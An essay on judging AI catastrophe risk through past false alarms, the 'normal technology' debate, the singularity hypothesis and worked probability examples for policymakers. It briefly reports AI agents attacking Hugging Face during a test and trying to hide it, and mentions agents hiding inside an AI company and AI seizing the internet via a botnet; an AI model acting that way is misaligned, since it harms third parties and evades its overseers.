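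Comparing places that took precautions with places that didn't can help show whether the precautions were needed. Before 2000, companies and governments spent years repairing software that stored years as two digits, and very little went wrong. The European Environment Agency (EEA) thought this "millennium bug" might be worth examining as a false alarm, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. Several countries that made far fewer repairs also had little trouble, which suggests that some of the work was unnecessary. But those countries may have been using software that others had already paid to fix.

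The same reasoning applies to biological weapons. The models in the laboratory trial ran without safety filters, so filters can't explain why AI failed to help more novices finish it. But filters might be part of the reason nobody is reported to have used AI to start an epidemic.

Prevention doesn't explain every failed warning, though. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines killed millions in that decade, far fewer than he predicted, partly because farmers grew much more food. Ehrlich can't take credit for averting the disaster, because he had written that mass starvation would come despite any emergency programmes. A warning is much easier to judge if its author says in advance what would prevent the harm.

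### Counting old alarms

One way to try to get around these difficulties is to count a large number of past warnings. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written by Hansen and Tickner for the EEA, collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm about health or the environment, and concluded that only four were false alarms: American warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, a mass vaccination against swine flu in 1976, the slow approval of irradiated food, and the extra corn that American farmers planted in 1971 for fear of a blight that didn't return. In about a third of the 88 cases the danger was real, and in another third the evidence was still unsettled.

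Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is no reason to avoid precautions. Their count supports this less well than it seems to, because a case qualified only if a government had regulated something and later evidence showed with high confidence that the suspected danger didn't exist. The four cases exclude the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism because no government restricted the vaccine, even though the scare led British parents to vaccinate fewer children. A critic writing for Cambridge Network objects to this rule and calls the judgement of "high confidence" subjective.

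A bigger problem is that most of the 88 cases came from a few books and articles by people who thought regulators overreacted. Four in 88 is the share of those critics' examples that met a strict definition, not the share of all warnings that turn out to be false. The EEA's first volume, in 2001, had the opposite slant because it contained only warnings that people should have heeded.

Memory creates the same slant without anyone intending it. Suppose people issue 1,000 warnings and 50 are right. If everyone remembers 40 of the 50 disasters but only 10 of the 950 false alarms, a historian relying on those memories will conclude that four in five warnings were right, when the true share was one in 20. A historian who collects embarrassing predictions will make the opposite error.

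Climate science offers a better test, because scientists published projections that others could compare with measurements. *Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) found that these projections had more often been too low than too high. In 2001, for example, the UN's climate panel projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but from 1993 to 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. Summer ice in the Arctic also shrank faster than the models projected. The panel's first report, however, had overestimated both temperature and sea level.

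Brysse and colleagues suggest that scientists value restraint, and so demand more evidence for a dramatic conclusion than for a dull one. Scientists may also fear being called alarmists. *The best case for worst case scenarios* (Gavin, 2019), by another climate scientist, questions this and points to colleagues who readily made dramatic claims. In the 2010s, some of them predicted that Arctic sea ice was about to vanish, based on little more than extending a curve. A fellow scientist replied below the article that such people are exceptions, that anyone who takes a bold position risks ridicule, and that committees tend to settle on what everybody can accept.

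Something similar could have happened with the *International AI Safety Report*, which drew on more than 100 experts and was too cautious about agents' abilities. But one example can't show that the committee was the cause, and forecasters working alone also underestimated AI. Insiders at AI companies have also shown little reluctance to sound dramatic lately. There are precedents for experts understating danger, as with sea levels, and for exaggerating it, as with Ehrlich. Neither precedent is much of a guide to AI unless there is a reason to think AI experts are making the same mistake.

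### Is AI like the electric motor?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who reviewed the election deepfakes, use past technologies as their precedent instead. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues against treating AI as "akin to a separate species". They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant.

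The electric motor is the classic example of how long such a technology can take. The newsletter Understanding AI recounts that companies began selling motors in the 1880s, but factories didn't use them widely until the 1920s. A steam-powered factory ran all its machines from one shaft. To get the full benefit of electricity, its owners had to give each workstation its own motor and rearrange the building, and learning how took years of trial and error. Computers also took decades. Intel sold its first general-purpose chips in the early 1970s, but the productivity boom that many people credit to computers ran from 1997 to 2004.

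These are good reference classes for AI's effect on jobs, where slow adoption is already visible, but much worse ones for loss of control. Slow adoption protects people only from harms that depend on adoption, and OpenAI's agents could attack Hugging Face during a test without any business having to reorganize first.

In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) largely concede this. They write that they paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies develop and test models, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. Kapoor and Narayanan are the best-known defenders of the "normal" view, so their admissions count for more than the same criticism from opponents such as AI Futures Project, whose *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that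 advanced AI will spread slowly.

But Kapoor and Narayanan think another part of their view has held up. They expected dangerous behaviour to become visible while it was still fairly harmless, and in July it did. The agents were bad at hiding what they had done, and the public reaction was fierce. *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar idea, the "Checkpoints for Intervention Argument", which is roughly that people will have many chances to step in before a disaster. The July incident partly supports this argument, because people did get a warning. But OpenAI had missed the importance of earlier signs, and warnings help only if somebody notices them and acts.

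Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says the "normal" view holds "unless and until" there is some break with the past, such as AI beginning to improve itself. Narayanan takes that possibility seriously but isn't very worried about it. Most people who fear a takeover expect such a break, so much of the disagreement is about how likely one is.

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, has argued for several years that the case for a dramatic break is weak. In Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, he explains that his main target is the singularity hypothesis, which holds that AI systems will grow more intelligent at an accelerating rate until they are far more intelligent than people.

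To illustrate the hypothesis, suppose an AI system takes two months to design a better one, which takes one month to design the next, which takes half a month, and so on. The total time is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which never exceeds four months however many steps there are. In theory, AI could improve without limit by the end of the fourth month. But this depends on each step being quicker than the one before. If better designs become harder to find as fast as AI becomes better at finding them, every step takes two months, and AI improves only twice in four months.

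Dario Amodei's statement that AI is speeding up its own development is some evidence that this feedback exists, but not that the steps will keep getting shorter. Thorstad complains that when he presses people on this, some retreat to a "weak" singularity, in which AI merely keeps improving. He is right that this is a different claim and needs its own defence. A weak singularity may still be enough to worry about, because an AI system wouldn't have to be vastly more intelligent than people to take over the internet with a botnet. Others, he says, accept his argument but point to separate reasons for concern, for which the evidence has improved.

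### Can anyone act on numbers this poor?

In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, another philosopher, Chappell (2026), thinks people can disagree about all of this and still agree that AI needs precautions. Chappell asks readers to accept that superintelligence has at least a 1% chance of arriving within five years, and that nobody can be confident humanity would long survive it. If both are true, the risk deserves urgent research and some precautionary measures, which Chappell doesn't specify.

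A commenter objected that superintelligence is unlikely in any particular decade, that today's language models aren't a step towards it, and that nobody can usefully study the safety of something that doesn't exist. Chappell replied that a decade of surprising progress isn't a typical one, and that someone who is 99% sure that progress will stall can still give superintelligence a 1% chance. This is a good reply on the probability, but Chappell didn't try to rebut the commenter's doubts about whether safety research achieves anything, which are harder to dismiss.

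What if somebody has a careful argument that the risk is far below 1%? Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such an argument gives the probability of disaster only if the argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of some disaster at one in a billion. There is a one in 1,000 chance that the report is seriously flawed, and if it is, the disaster has a one in 1,000 chance of happening. The chance that both the report is flawed and the disaster happens is then one in a million, so the real risk is about 1,000 times what the report stated. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong. A one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is plausible. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that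 between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal faced as much scrutiny as the top ones.

The same formula lowers very high estimates. If an argument implies a 99% chance of doom but has a 20% chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 5% if it were flawed, the total risk is about 80%. Ord and colleagues stress that the correction matters most for extreme numbers. It changes an estimate of 10% very little, and it can't turn a hunch into a measurement, because usually nobody can calculate the risk that remains if the argument is flawed.

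Narayanan and Kapoor point to this weakness in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They write that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, people would ask for the evidence. An insurer can justify a driver's risk with records of similar drivers, and an astronomer can justify the risk from asteroids with physics and a count of smaller impacts. Somebody who puts extinction from AI at 10% has no comparable evidence for the number and is reporting a feeling.

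A good track record doesn't solve this. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event but never gives an answer below 1%. For a risk of one in a million, that answer is 10,000 times too high. But the habit would barely affect the forecaster's overall accuracy. Researchers using the Brier score would need on the order of a trillion forecasts to be confident that someone without the habit was better. So even a superforecaster's 0.38% could be far too high, and researchers couldn't tell from any accuracy score.

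Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasters can also guess too low. But they put the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit other people's freedom, because a government should be able to explain its reasons to the people who lose out from its decision. That is a serious objection to banning something because the median answer in a survey was 5%.

Uncertainty doesn't excuse a government from making a judgement. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching it in cold weather. The engineers had no large trials to draw on either, and NASA still had to decide whether to launch. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, also defends the use of probabilities for such events. A stated number at least lets other people see what a policy assumes. A minister who calls the risk "remote"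 is also guessing, but nobody can tell what probability the minister has in mind.

Uncertainty also weakens the case against restrictions, as a reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's article pointed out. Narayanan and Kapoor are confident that restricting AI development would probably make extinction more likely, but nobody can score that forecast any better than the forecasts they reject.

Some people worry that this way of reasoning would justify anything, because a person can always claim a tiny chance of an enormous disaster. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging. *Big Bang, Low Bar* answers that the probabilities people claim for AI are "very far from tiny". They are, but Narayanan and Kapoor object that these claims have no basis. Chappell's argument therefore depends on giving the claims some weight, though even a little makes it hard to reject.

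Narayanan and Kapoor disagree less with Chappell about policy. They want governments to adopt measures that would help even if the risk is negligible, and in their 2025 guide to AI as Normal Technology they recommend resilience, the ability to absorb shocks and adapt. Chappell could support all of that, but disagrees with them about measures that make sense only if the risk is large.

### Two views, one estimate

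The formula from Ord and colleagues can also combine two people's opinions. Suppose a government official hears one view that puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and another that puts it at 10%. The official finds the reassuring view much more convincing and gives it 80% trust, leaving 20% for the worried one. The combined risk is

0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 10% = 0.08% + 2% = 2.08%

The official is fairly sure that the risk is 0.1%, but should act as if it were about 2%. Almost all of that 2% comes from the higher estimate, which the official thinks is probably wrong.

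| Trust in the worried view | Combined risk | Share that comes from the worried view |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.08% | 96% |
| 10% | 1.09% | 92% |
| 2% | 0.30% | 67% |
| 0.2% | 0.12% | 17% |

The official can't ignore the worried view just because it is probably wrong. The combined risk gets close to 0.1% only if the official is almost certain that the worried view is wrong, and the record of AI forecasts gives little reason for such certainty. Lowering the reassuring estimate from 0.1% to 0.01% would reduce the total only from 2.08% to 2.01%. Sceptics who want to bring the total down would therefore do better to show what is wrong with the worried view, as Thorstad does.

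The official still has to estimate the 20%, however, and lowering it to 2% cuts the risk by a factor of seven. Evidence about AI's abilities, such as the July attack, should change that trust somewhat, but the figure still depends largely on how persuasive the official finds some untested arguments. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly say that the official is still guessing, now about how much to trust a view instead of about the risk itself. The official could also have chosen the wrong two views, since somebody else might put the risk at 50% or think that AI would prevent more disasters than it causes.

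The 2.08% is also an estimate that neither side believes. Bates's *'Dissolving' AI Risk* gives a best estimate of 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, but warns that means are misleading when estimates differ by orders of magnitude, because a few very dangerous possible worlds can dominate them. In the official's case, there is an 80% chance that the danger is slight and that expensive precautions would be mostly wasted. The average is still the right number for expected losses, but an official who acts on it will probably seem to have overreacted.

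### The price of overreacting

Precautions can cause deaths as well as cost money. Suppose the catastrophe would kill 100 million people, and the official could halve its probability by slowing AI development. Suppose also that the delay would hold back new medicines, and 600,000 people would die as a result.

| | 20% trust in the worried view | 2% trust |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths without action | 2,080,000 | 298,000 |
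| Expected lives saved by halving the risk | 1,040,000 | 149,000 |
| Lives lost through the delay | 600,000 | 600,000 |
| Net effect | 440,000 saved | 451,000 lost |

The same policy is a great success or a serious mistake, depending on a level of trust that nobody can measure. The other inputs are invented too. A slowdown might not halve the risk, and could even increase it if a less careful company or country took the lead as a result.

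Research looks good by comparison. If the official could learn which view was right before deciding, there would be a 20% chance of finding that the worried view was correct, and slowing down would then save 4.4 million lives after subtracting the harm done by the delay. Otherwise the official would do nothing and lose nothing. The average gain is 880,000 lives, twice the gain from acting without knowing. Real research seldom gives such a clear answer, or gives it in time, but this is a good reason to take the research half of Chappell's conclusion seriously even while doubting the rest.

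Research has to compete with other uses of the money, though. Thorstad says that charities have shifted hundreds of millions of dollars a year, if not billions, away from work such as saving lives at $5,000 each. At that price, $1 billion would save 200,000 lives. If spending it on AI safety instead cut the official's risk by a tenth, it would save about 208,000 lives in expectation at 20% trust, but only 30,000 at 2%. Jacob Haimes, who interviewed Thorstad, estimated that AI safety received about $180 million in 2024, a tiny sum next to the $150 billion that private investors put into AI that year. But some of the safety donors might otherwise have given their money to fight malaria, which AI companies were not going to do with theirs.

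The swine flu vaccination of 1976 is a real example of an overreaction that caused harm. Twelve soldiers at a base in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain that resembled the Spanish flu, and one died. As far as officials knew, a major epidemic had followed every new strain. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. The vaccine cost $135 million, and 40 million people received it. The epidemic never came, and Hansen and Tickner report that the campaign led to some deaths. The decision may still have been reasonable given the evidence at the time, since the flu pandemic of 1957 had killed about 70,000 people in the United States.

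One of the government's advisers had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. The AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* similarly want tools for slowing AI that stay in reserve for now. This gives up much less than slowing down now, so someone with only 2% trust in the worried view could reasonably support it. Officials rejected storage in 1976 because they thought people would die before the vaccine reached them. The plan for AI also works only if the warning comes early enough. Kapoor and Narayanan expect that it will, but Ajeya Cotra expects agents to be able to hide inside an AI company by early 2027.
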